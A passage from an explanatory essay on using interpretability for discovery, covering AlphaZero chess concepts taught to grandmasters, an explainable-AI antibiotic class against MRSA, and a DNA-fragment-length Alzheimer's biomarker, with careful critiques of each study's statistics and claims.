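The teachability filter tests whether another network can learn the concept from examples. The team looked for other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. As the "student", they used a snapshot of AlphaZero from partway through its training that chose the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage removed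 97.6% of the candidates.

For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It improved much less on the concept's test positions than the student trained on the concept. After fifty passes through a small set of examples, the concept-trained student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. However, it also improved more on *random* positions than the student trained on random positions did. The chosen positions seem to be good chess lessons in general, so the student's progress does not come only from learning one concept.

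The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The team ran positions from both through the network and extracted a set of basic directions from each, from which the activations can be rebuilt. They then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from *k* of the human directions and from *k* of AlphaZero's:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

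They kept a concept only if this was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of those left after the first filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

The novelty test is easy to pass. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions taken from those games have an advantage in reconstructing them. A direction that is rare in human games may also represent an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get the chance to play. As a second safeguard, the team looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker. This makes the concepts more likely to be advanced, but it doesn't show that people lack them.

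Other studies also provide evidence that chess networks hold both familiar and unfamiliar ideas. The earlier study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The lower accuracy means that the human concepts are harder to read in the deeper layers, but it doesn't show that new ideas worth teaching have replaced them.

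A vector can also fit the constraints without influencing the network's play. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues tested for this influence, which a probe cannot do, by strengthening a concept's direction in the activations and checking whether the network's choice of moves changed accordingly. They ran the test on chess themes that people had already labelled, so it supports the general method of extracting vectors but is not direct evidence that AlphaZero uses the particular concepts the grandmasters studied. The main text of the journal version omits the test.

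### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, White is about to play the ninth move of a game. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a square near the centre, following the usual advice to bring pieces out and control the middle of the board. AlphaZero moves the bishop to a more advanced square, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn one square. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. White seems to have gained nothing and given Black a free move.

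But Black's king soon shelters behind that group of pawns, which the push has weakened. Four moves after the first bishop move, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players count a queen as nine points and the other two as six together, so the trade breaks one of the first rules a beginner learns. The trade doesn't lead to immediate checkmate, and White carries on developing pieces. White has the better game, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square.

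In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to give away a pawn near its own king to open up the position. A grandmaster called the idea "not natural". The team admits that it is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common, and nobody has a definition that would let a player recognise a third example. The team roughly describes the concept as White using short-term threats for long-term or preventive ends, often while improving the placement of its pieces. They also built a graph of how it relates to concepts that people have named, and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces.

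How much of this is knowledge is also debatable. Players have long known that provoking a weakness can be worthwhile. The grandmaster missed that it was worthwhile here, which AlphaZero established by searching through the consequences. Schut and colleagues say they are interested only in superhuman knowledge, not sheer computing power, but a puzzle whose answer depends on the position of one pawn requires a lot of calculation. If solving these puzzles takes only calculation, studying one should not help with the next.

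### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The test had three phases. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried four new puzzles for each concept. The team randomly divided the puzzles between the first and last phases. It never told the players which puzzles belonged together, and it gave them no written explanation of the concepts. Chess teachers often work this way, by setting a series of puzzles on a theme, and it meant the team didn't have to explain concepts that it could barely describe.

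Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, of which 24 to 32 were different, because the second phase repeated the puzzles from the first. According to the preprint, the players worked at home and had about five hours, and a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This stricter marking makes lucky guesses less of a concern, but it relies on the judgement of whoever marked the answers.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
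|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The published gain for the fourth player is 6 percentage points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16, or 44%. Calculated with 15 puzzles, the gain is 9 points.

All four grandmasters improved overall, but scores rose on only eight of the 13 concepts, staying the same on three and falling on two. On the concept with the queen sacrifice, the player solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two of four after it. Schut and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures, including that some concepts are harder to teach, that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that a player may have overthought them. With only four puzzles before and four after, chance alone would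 also produce some failures. A player who had a one-in-three chance of solving each puzzle and learned nothing would, on average, improve on four or five of the 13 concepts and get worse on as many. The grandmasters did somewhat better than that, but a sign test, which considers only the direction of each change, gives a p-value of 0.11.

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to be consistent with the counts. Even if the 13 changes were as similar to one another as the published totals permit, the standard error would be about 0.32. In that most favourable case, the gain would still be statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

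### What else could explain the gain

Unlike the student network, the grandmasters had no comparison group, so their improvement may not show that they learned the concepts. After looking through a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player may simply expect the answer to be a quiet, odd-looking move and search for one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think top players are less prone to it because they look for unobvious ideas anyway. That is plausible, but these players had missed three quarters of the puzzles at the first attempt. Studying one concept also made the student network better at unrelated positions, which suggests that some of the grandmasters' improvement may be general too.

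The scoring adds to the difficulty because "correct" meant AlphaZero's move, so the test measures agreement with AlphaZero. The program is so much stronger than any person that its move will usually be better. Still, a player who has learned to expect surprises will agree with it more often on surprising puzzles, and in a real game players aren't told that a position contains a surprise. The study did not measure whether the players' results in ordinary games improved.

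People can also learn from a superhuman program without anyone extracting concepts from it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports, citing a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues, that human Go players improved because of the creative moves of superhuman programs. Chess players already had a book, *Game Changer*, that analysed ideas that recur in AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may therefore have improved simply because they studied a stronger player's solutions, in which case any hard positions would have worked.

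A control group could settle this by studying AlphaZero's solutions to positions chosen without the concept vectors. World champions are hard to recruit, but the existing four could have provided a partial control. Each studied different concepts, so the team could also have tested each player on some puzzles from the others' sets. If learning was specific, players should improve more on the concepts they studied. This would have taken more of the players' time, which Schut and colleagues chose to use for covering more concepts.

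Despite these gaps, this is a demanding way to test an explanation, because experts must solve unseen puzzles without the program's help. Their results show whether they can now do something they could not do before. Many studies instead ask experts whether they like an explanation, which measures how convincing it is. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but they could have said the same without getting better at the puzzles. Improvement does not prove that the explanation is faithful, because a player might learn a different rule that leads to the same moves. To claim that AlphaZero's network contains the concept, a researcher would need evidence from the network, such as amplification tests on the new concepts.

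### Other networks and new words

Outsiders cannot repeat the extraction on AlphaZero, because its code and games are proprietary, but they can study Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) keeps the contrast between good and inferior lines, but uses a sparse autoencoder to look for many strategic concepts at once and sorts them into a taxonomy. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies related methods to break down more of the internal computation of a network of this kind. The experiment with grandmasters is easier to repeat. Schut and colleagues published every puzzle they used, so another team could give them to a larger group of strong players, with a control group, without access to AlphaZero.

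Puzzles can teach chess concepts because chess has compact positions with checkable answers. Been Kim, one of the team, has turned to language for other subjects. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that people and machines have different concepts, and that even those they appear to share would differ on close inspection. They therefore propose inventing new words that both people and models could use in ordinary sentences.

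*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tries this with language models. The researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train the word's internal representation on examples of some behaviour, such as giving incorrect answers. They then ask the model what the word means. For the word trained on incorrect answers, the model's replies described giving incorrect answers. The researchers knew this was right because they had chosen the behaviour. If only the machine had the concept, they would have to judge the definition by its effects.

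A model's definition of a concept can influence its behavior even when it doesn't help a person understand the concept. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a model that had learned a new word for one-sentence answers and gave "lack" as a synonym. This makes no sense to an English speaker, but asking the model for "a lack answer" made its responses much shorter. The request tests whether the word influences the model, as amplifying a vector does for the vector.

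Conversation might help with such cases. Schut and colleagues suggest that players could learn more if they could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, because they would find out why their solution fails. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) extends this idea to language models that track what the user knows and misunderstands, and adapt their explanations over many turns. A model that adapts to its user may also drift towards whatever the user finds convincing, so it is especially important to test users at the end on unseen problems that they solve alone.

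## A class of antibiotics found through a network's chemical rationales

Few people play chess well enough to test a new chess concept, but a chemist who gets an idea for an antibiotic from a network can buy the compound and see whether it stops bacteria from growing.

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2023) looked for drugs against *Staphylococcus aureus*, especially its methicillin-resistant strains (MRSA). MRSA infects more than 80,000 people a year in the United States and kills more than 10,000, according to MIT News' *Using AI, MIT researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*.

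The same laboratory, led by James Collins at MIT, had already used a neural network to find halicin, an antibacterial compound. That network learned from tests of 2,335 compounds on *E. coli*, according to *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining*. It could rank molecules, but it didn't show why they ranked as they did. The new study used far more data and added a way to find which part of a molecule accounts for its high score.

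### From 12 million compounds to two

The researchers exposed *S. aureus* to 39,312 compounds and recorded which ones stopped its growth. They also tested the compounds on human liver cancer cells, muscle cells and lung cells, because many chemicals that kill bacteria would also harm the patient. They then trained graph neural networks on the results.

A graph here is a set of points (atoms) joined by lines (chemical bonds). The network gives each atom a list of numbers describing properties such as its element. It then updates each atom's numbers using those of the atoms bonded to it. After a few rounds, an atom's numbers reflect its surroundings as well as the atom itself. Finally, the network combines the numbers for all the atoms into one probability. Some networks estimated the probability that a compound was antibacterial, and others that it was toxic to one of the three cell types.

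The trained networks scored 12,076,365 compounds. The researchers kept those with high predicted activity, low predicted toxicity, an unfamiliar structure and properties suitable for a drug. *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), a summary by Wong and Collins in Nature, reports that this left 3,646, or about one in 3,300. The researchers computed rationales for 380 of these and identified five classes of molecules, each with its own substructure. In all, they tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. The two most promising, compounds 1 and 2, came from the same class.

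### How the search finds a rationale

A rationale is a small piece of a molecule that the network still scores highly when the rest is gone. This kind of search comes from *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* (2020), by Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola. *AdaptMol* (2025), a more recent study that uses it, defines a rationale *S* as a connected piece of the molecule with

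*r*(*S*) ≥ *δ* and |*S*| ≤ 20

Here *r*(*S*) is the network's score for the piece on its own, *δ* is a threshold the researchers choose, and |*S*| is the number of atoms in the piece.

Suppose a molecule has 24 atoms in five parts joined in a row, and the threshold is 0.7. The scores in this example are invented.

| What is left of the molecule | Atoms | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tail, ring A, linker, ring B, cap | 24 | 0.82 |
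| Tail, ring A, linker, ring B | 21 | 0.79 |
| Ring A, linker, ring B, cap | 19 | 0.80 |
| Ring A, linker, ring B | 16 | 0.76 |
| Ring A, linker | 10 | 0.30 |
| Linker, ring B | 10 | 0.21 |

Removing the tail and the cap hardly changes the score, but also removing either ring drops it far below the threshold. The rationale is therefore the smallest piece that passes, which consists of both rings and the linker.

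A row of five parts has only 15 connected pieces, and a program could score them all. A real molecule can be cut up in far too many ways for that, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, the method that AlphaZero uses to explore lines of play. Each step deletes a bond or a ring at the edge of the molecule. After a series of deletions, the program scores the remaining piece and credits that score to each deletion in the series. For every deletion it records the number of tries, *N*, and the total score, *W*, and it uses the average, *W*/*N*, to guide later choices. If three attempts that began by removing the tail ended with scores of 0.76, 0.30 and 0.76, that deletion averages 0.61. If two attempts that went on to remove ring A ended with scores of 0.21 and 0.15, that deletion averages only 0.18. The program will then mostly try other deletions, though it still occasionally tries ones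 it has neglected.

A rationale shows what is enough to support a prediction. *MPGE* (2026) argues that people also need to know which deletions would change the prediction and what can change without affecting it. If the tail in the example contained a second group that the network scores highly, the two rings and linker would still be a rationale, but removing them would leave the score high. A chemist who took them to be the only source of the predicted activity would be wrong.

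### What a chemist can do with a substructure

A substructure shows a chemist which part of a compound to keep. She can hold the rings and linker fixed, swap the tail and cap for other groups, and look for a relative that is more potent or dissolves better. She can also seek a patent on the core with a range of attachments. A ranked list shows her only which compound to buy first, and if that one turns out to be unstable or toxic, she can only move to the next.

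She can also compare the substructure with known drugs. Penicillin and its relatives share a ring of four atoms, so a rationale built around that ring would suggest that the network had only found more of a family of drugs that many bacteria already resist. If the rationale is instead a reactive group that damages all kinds of proteins, she can drop the compound before paying for it. Her knowledge of chemistry lets her judge the rationale, just as the doctors' knowledge of asthma let them judge the pneumonia model.

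### Results in bacteria, human cells and mice

Cayman Chemical, a laboratory supplier, lists compound 1 as stopping the growth of *S. aureus* at 2 µg/ml and of MRSA at 4 µg/ml. The median concentrations needed to stop the growth of 40 antibiotic-resistant strains from patients ranged from 2 to 16 µg/ml. The compound did not harm the three types of human cell at 10 µM. For a molecule of typical drug size, 10 µM is about 3 to 5 µg/ml, close to the concentration that stops MRSA, so this result alone does not establish a wide safety margin.

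The researchers then treated MRSA infections in mice with weakened immune systems. They applied a 1% preparation of compound 1 to infected skin wounds. For a deeper infection in the thigh, they injected 80 mg per kilogram of body weight into the abdomen. MIT News reports that the number of bacteria fell tenfold in both experiments and attributes this effect to both compounds. The summary in Nature reports the effect only for compound 1. A tenfold drop leaves one bacterium in ten, although a normal immune system would help to clear the rest.

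Other experiments suggested that the compounds work by breaking down the electrochemical gradient across bacterial membranes, which bacteria use to make ATP, the molecule that stores energy for the cell. The compounds seem to do little damage to human membranes. The rationale did not contribute to this finding. Wong and Collins describe their models as "mechanism agnostic", since the networks take in chemical structures but no information about what those structures do inside a cell.

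### How much the rationale added

The networks and filters had reduced 12 million compounds to a few thousand before the team turned to rationales, so the predictions may account for most of the success. Lynn Silver, a consultant whom Nature asked for comment, thought the system "may well improve the odds" of finding new classes compared with random screening. Her judgement is about the whole system and would be true even if the rationales contributed nothing.

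Wong and Collins make the stronger claim that their approach "substantially increases true discovery rates", meaning the share of tested compounds that prove active. The paper's evidence is that active compounds were more common in the classes derived from rationales, but only nine of the 283 tested compounds belonged to those classes. MDedge's *How the New MRSA Antibiotic Cracked AI’s ‘Black Box’* wrongly places all 283 in those classes, which makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

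With nine compounds, each extra hit raises the hit rate by 11 percentage points. If rationales were useless and every high-scoring compound had a 20% chance of being active, a batch of nine would still produce four or more hits about 9% of the time. The nine are also not independent trials, because members of a class resemble one another. Compounds 1 and 2 are nearly the same molecule, so their success is closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

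An ablation removes one component of a system to measure how much worse the rest performs. Comparing compounds that share a rationale with compounds that don't is only a rough substitute, since the two groups may differ in other ways, such as their initial scores. A better comparison would take the top compounds from the same predictions, group them by structural similarity, and test equal numbers from these groups and from the rationale classes. Chemists have grouped compounds this way for decades without looking inside a network, and the method might well have put compounds 1 and 2 together. There is therefore a good case for using rationales to organise a chemist's work, but only a weak case that they raise the hit rate.

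### Whether the rationale is faithful

Wong told MDedge that the method can pinpoint which substructure is "causative instead of just correlated" with high antibiotic activity. At best, the method shows which substructure causes the network to give a molecule a high score. To learn whether that substructure is responsible for killing the bacteria, chemists have to alter it in versions of the molecule and test them.

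The rationale may also misrepresent how the network made its prediction. The networks learned from whole molecules, and a fragment can be unlike anything in the training data, so its score may mean little. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) makes this objection to methods that mask parts of the input. It proposes a network called SEAL, whose prediction is a sum of contributions from fragments, much as the pneumonia model's was a sum of curves. A chemist can then remove a fragment's contribution from the sum without giving the network an incomplete molecule.

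Tree search makes the problem worse because it scores many pieces of molecules and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so it tends to keep those that the network overrates. Wong and colleagues looked for rationales that several molecules share, which gives some protection against flukes but not against a piece that the network overrates wherever it appears.

*WOMBAT* (2026) tested explanation methods on a small network whose logic was known in advance, so each explanation could be marked right or wrong. One method, SubgraphX, from *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021), closely resembles the rationale search but prunes atoms instead of bonds. It did not explain any of 100 molecules perfectly. Its AUROC for picking out the atoms that mattered averaged 0.656, where chance is 0.5. The best of the seven methods averaged 0.788 and was perfect on only 3 of 9,999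 molecules.

The bond-deleting search was not one of the seven methods. It might do better, since several of them failed by overlooking the atom next to a fluorine, and *WOMBAT* suggests that masking the connections between atoms could help with this. Still, a rationale can look chemically sensible without being faithful. The review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* overstates the evidence when it says the antibiotic study "proved that ML models in drug discovery could achieve good interpretability".

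### Why an imperfect explanation was good enough

Compound 1 stops MRSA whether or not the rationale describes the network correctly. If a rationale is wrong, the chemist buys a few compounds that do nothing, and she soon finds this out from a growth test. She can therefore work with explanations that would be too unreliable for a clinician deciding on a treatment the same day. This depends on the test being quick. Checking a suspected blood marker for Alzheimer's disease, for instance, requires new groups of patients and takes much longer than growing bacteria.

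Experiments catch only the mistake of selecting a bad substructure. If the search misses a good one, nobody tests the compounds that contain it, so the mistake goes unnoticed. Like the grandmasters' improvement, success in the laboratory also doesn't show that the explanation was faithful.

### The compounds since 2023

Collins's group passed its findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit he had helped start, which planned to study the compounds' chemical properties and possible clinical use. Wong and Collins acknowledged that they still needed to predict activity in other conditions, such as in the presence of blood serum proteins, since a drug that sticks to these proteins may never reach the bacteria. Cayman Chemical sells compound 1 under the name "MRSA antibiotic 1", with a warning that it is not for use in people or animals.

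The substructures may prove more useful than the compounds. Wong told MDedge that designing new antibiotics from them had been one of the team's main efforts since the paper came out. Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola had invented the rationale search for a similar purpose. They extracted a rationale for each property they wanted and merged the rationales where they overlapped. They then generated new molecules from the merged rationales.

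In 2025, an MIT team reported in *Cell* that it had used generative AI to design two antibiotic candidates, NG1 against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and DN1 against MRSA. Both worked in animals, but according to Ya Libnan's *AI is helping scientists invent new weapons against superbugs* (2026), they need further development and clinical trials.

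## A blood test for Alzheimer's disease and the signal its model used

A classifier built on Pleiades, a model of human DNA from the AI neuroscience company Prima Mente, seemed to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples, but the company didn't know which of thousands of possible signals the classifier was using. Each possible blood marker takes a long time to check, so the company had to choose carefully which one to test first.

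Prima Mente worked with Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Their joint report from January 2026, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, concludes that the classifier relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments. This surprised the researchers, who had expected chemical tags on the DNA to matter most.

### Fragments of DNA in the blood

When cells die, some of their DNA enters the bloodstream as short fragments called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools, with a short linker of DNA between them. An enzyme in dying cells cuts the DNA between the spools, as the review *Liquid biopsy epigenetics* explains. About 147 base pairs (the units of DNA length) wrap around each spool, and the linker adds about 20. The most common fragment length is therefore about 167 base pairs, according to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution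 resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*. DNA fragments from tumours tend to be shorter, so cancer researchers already study fragment length as a possible early sign of disease.

Cell-free DNA also carries methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. Their pattern differs between cell types, so it can suggest whether a fragment came from, say, a brain cell or an immune cell.

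Pleiades was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each either one letter of DNA or a mark for a methyl group. Goodfire studied the largest version, which has 7 billion parameters. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations for blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were similar in age and sex. The samples contained over 30 billion DNA fragments, but the company used only those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. The classifier summarises the fragments in each region, then combines the regions into one prediction for the person.

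### What the network contains and what it uses

The researchers first trained probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, and its position in the genome less accurately. This shows that length and methylation were available to the disease classifier, but it might have used only one of them or neither.

To find out what the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied gradient attribution to its features. In its simplest form, this method calculates

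contribution = activation × gradient

where the gradient is the change in the disease score for each unit of change in the feature. Suppose that one feature tracks length and has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.4, while another tracks methylation and has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.02. The length feature contributes 1.2 to the score and the methylation feature only 0.1, although a probe might read both equally well. In the real classifier, nine features accounted for most of the performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

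A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, so it can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing the feature. Removing the feature and running the classifier again is a more direct test. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, a page for prospective customers, mentions removing the main signals to look for weaker ones but gives no results.

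The label "length" is also uncertain, because a feature that correlates with length may carry some information about methylation too. Fragments with less methylation are generally shorter, according to the review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, and *FinaleMe* (Liu, Reed and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to predict methylation from fragmentation patterns.

As further evidence, the researchers plotted Pleiades' representations of fragments in three dimensions. The representations lay along a U-shaped curve, ordered by fragment length. The researchers took changes in how sharply the curve bends as a sign that the network represents some lengths more precisely than others. But the report describes the curvature at 167 base pairs as a minimum in one place and a peak in another, so this part of the argument is hard to assess.

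### A simple model of fragment length

If fragment length is enough to detect Alzheimer's, a simple model given only fragment lengths should be able to do it. The researchers calculated seven length statistics, such as the average and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a spool, for each of 354 regions, giving 2,478 candidate variables. They replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions to reduce the effect of differences in how laboratories had handled the samples. If slow handling raised the average lengths in three regions from 160, 165 and 170 to 165, 170 and 175, the ranks would stay the same.

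They drew 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 variables that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. The final model was a logistic regression on these 11 variables. They tested it on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, which differed from the first mainly in age and method of diagnosis. For comparison, they used the same procedure to build models from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

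| Variables in the model | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Decoding Bio, in *BioByte 146*, compares these results with an AUROC of 0.82 for Pleiades in its original preprint. The preprint's figure seems to come from the 81-person cohort, so the two are not directly comparable and don't show that the simple model is as good as the large one.

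The simple model also tests a slightly different idea from the one the autoencoder suggested. The nine features track the lengths of individual fragments, whereas ranking discards a person's overall fragment length and keeps only the differences between regions. If Pleiades' classifier relies on overall length, the simple model succeeds for a different reason. Comparing the two models' predictions person by person would help show whether they use the same signal.

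### How much 25 people can show

If the test group had 12 patients and 13 controls, there would be 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the model ranked about 122 of them correctly. Each patient would appear in 13 pairs, so one unusual patient could move the score by up to 0.08. Including all three kinds of variable in the model improves the score by less than that, from 0.78 to 0.84.

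The intervals for length and methylation overlap between 0.56 and 0.79. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, especially when both models are tested on the same people. As a rough guide, if the two models were equally good and their errors were unrelated, a gap of 0.23 or more would appear about 15% of the time. A paired test would be more informative, but the report doesn't include one. The report's claim that fragment length "generalizes better" than the other signals is therefore plausible but unproven.

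The way the variables were selected adds little support. Even if none of the 2,478 candidates were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would pass a conventional significance test by chance. Resampling removes variables that depend on a few individuals, but every resample comes from the same 81 people, so it won't remove a chance association that holds across the whole group.

Goodfire tested its own summary statistics, not other teams' classifiers, so the score of 0.55 does not show that methylation is useless for detecting Alzheimer's. One of those teams reports in a preprint, *Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiles Enable Disease-Specific Detection*, that methylation can identify the disease. However, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025) compared methylation in patients and controls and found no single position in the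 genome that differed significantly after correction for the number of positions tested.

Macías and colleagues also measured fragment length in 35 patients and 35 controls. The median was 167 base pairs in patients and 165 in controls, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.451). This need not contradict Goodfire's result, because it concerns each person's overall fragment length, which Goodfire's ranking removes. It does make a simple test based on overall length look unpromising.

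### Disease or sample handling

Suppose the patients' blood sat in the tube longer than the controls' blood. Blood cells break down while a sample sits, and they release long pieces of DNA. A network trained on these samples could learn to detect the delay. Probes would then find fragment length in its activations, and attribution would show that the network used it. Both findings would be correct, but the signal would be useless for diagnosis.

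Such effects do occur. *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns* examined blood samples from cancer patients. Samples from a hospital near the laboratory waited up to six hours, and those from distant hospitals waited up to 24. The paper concluded that long fragments can come from cells that release DNA during the wait. In *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, fragments were shorter in samples processed immediately than in archived ones, and measured length also varied with the extraction kit. Macías and colleagues found DNA outside the expected size range in about half of their samples and had to adjust their methylation analysis for it.

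Ranking the regions helps only if a delay affects them all equally. Differences between the people themselves are harder to remove. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, which covers 1,446 people, found that fragment sizes change with age, and *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* found differences after a stroke. Matching the Oxford patients and controls for age deals with the age effect, but if more of the patients had damaged blood vessels, the model might be detecting that damage.

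Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect a confounder, some other difference between the patients and the controls. Unlike the asthma term in the pneumonia model, a false pattern here would not look wrong to an expert, because nobody yet knows how Alzheimer's should affect fragment length in these regions.

The researchers also tested the final classifier on a Parkinson's disease dataset, where it scored 0.51 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62), no better than chance. They interpret this as a sign that it detects Alzheimer's and not neurodegeneration in general. But a classifier can also fail because a new dataset comes from different people or a different laboratory. The case for a specific signal would be much stronger if the dataset had also included Alzheimer's patients and the classifier had identified them.

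### Interpretability as a way to rank hypotheses

Goodfire describes the study's contribution as "hypothesis triage", which means using a model's internals to decide what to test first. This is a modest claim, and mistakes are tolerable because a false lead would waste some of Prima Mente's laboratory time but wouldn't give any patient a wrong diagnosis.

The ranking still has to be better than one scientists could produce without looking inside the model. Fragment length was already familiar from cancer research, and the report compares only three kinds of signal. The researchers took some of the length model's size ranges from the curve they had found in Pleiades' representations. But the cut-off that mattered most fits what biologists already knew about how DNA winds around its protein spools, so someone who had never looked inside Pleiades could probably have built a similar model. Medina,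 Vulpescu and colleagues (2026) arrived at fragmentation by another route, building on earlier work in cancer. Their study, published in March, covered 1,576 people with liver disease and other conditions, some of them neurodegenerative.

Pleiades mainly supplied a reason to try length before methylation, and the one comparison made so far favours that order. A proper test of triage would rank many candidate signals by attribution, then check those at the top and bottom of the list in new patients. If the top signals held up more often, the method would be worth the effort. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library that also applies sparse autoencoders to DNA models and relates their features to biological measurements, describes its tool as an initial step and not a fully validated method of discovery.

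Both companies gain from a favourable result. Prima Mente wants to move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Goodfire uses the project to advertise its platform. The report openly states that its samples are small, but GEN, a biotechnology magazine, was less careful and wrote that Pleiades had "demonstrated" that fragmentation patterns can act as a new class of Alzheimer's marker.

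### Validation since January 2026

Goodfire said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and it says on its customer page that a publication is coming. As of early October 2026, no peer-reviewed version of the fragment-length analysis seems to have appeared. The Pleiades preprint, *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, claims high accuracy on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's in its abstract. A later paper on the model, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, is listed at two machine-learning conferences in 2026, and its abstract mentions neither disease.

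A British study called SANDBOX could provide a better test, although Goodfire doesn't say whether this is the validation it has in mind. According to MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025), Prima Mente sponsors the study, Imperial College London leads it, and it aims to enrol 1,000 patients. The Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* lists epigenetic markers among the blood tests. The patients are waiting for a memory clinic appointment and have no diagnosis when they join, so staff can't handle the blood of Alzheimer's patients differently. The study also compares people who all have memory problems, which is the comparison a clinic needs. Recruitment began in Wales in October 2025, but NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page still describes the Edinburgh site as in setup, with a start date of September 2026.

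Any new marker will also have to compete with protein tests. The FDA cleared two more in August 2026, bringing the total to four (O'Sullivan, 2026, *FDA clears 2 new Alzheimer's blood tests*). GEN gives Pleiades a "success rate" of 89%, rising to 97% with protein markers such as pTau-217, but doesn't define the measure. Those figures show how much the proteins add to Pleiades, but a clinic that already has a protein test needs to know how much Pleiades, or fragment length alone, would add to that test.

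## Models that predict planets and cells without learning the laws behind them

Even a faithful explanation of a model describes only what the model computes, and a model can predict well without learning the mechanism that produced its data. The Alzheimer's researchers hoped that a signal inside a model would reflect a fact about the disease, but nobody can check how much of the disease's mechanism the model learned. Planetary motion is a better test because physicists already know the law.

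Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used it for this purpose. In the 17th century, Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted positions very well, but they didn't explain the ellipses or apply to anything besides orbits. Newton's law of gravitation did both. It gives the force between two bodies as

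*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like this law.

### Ten million solar systems

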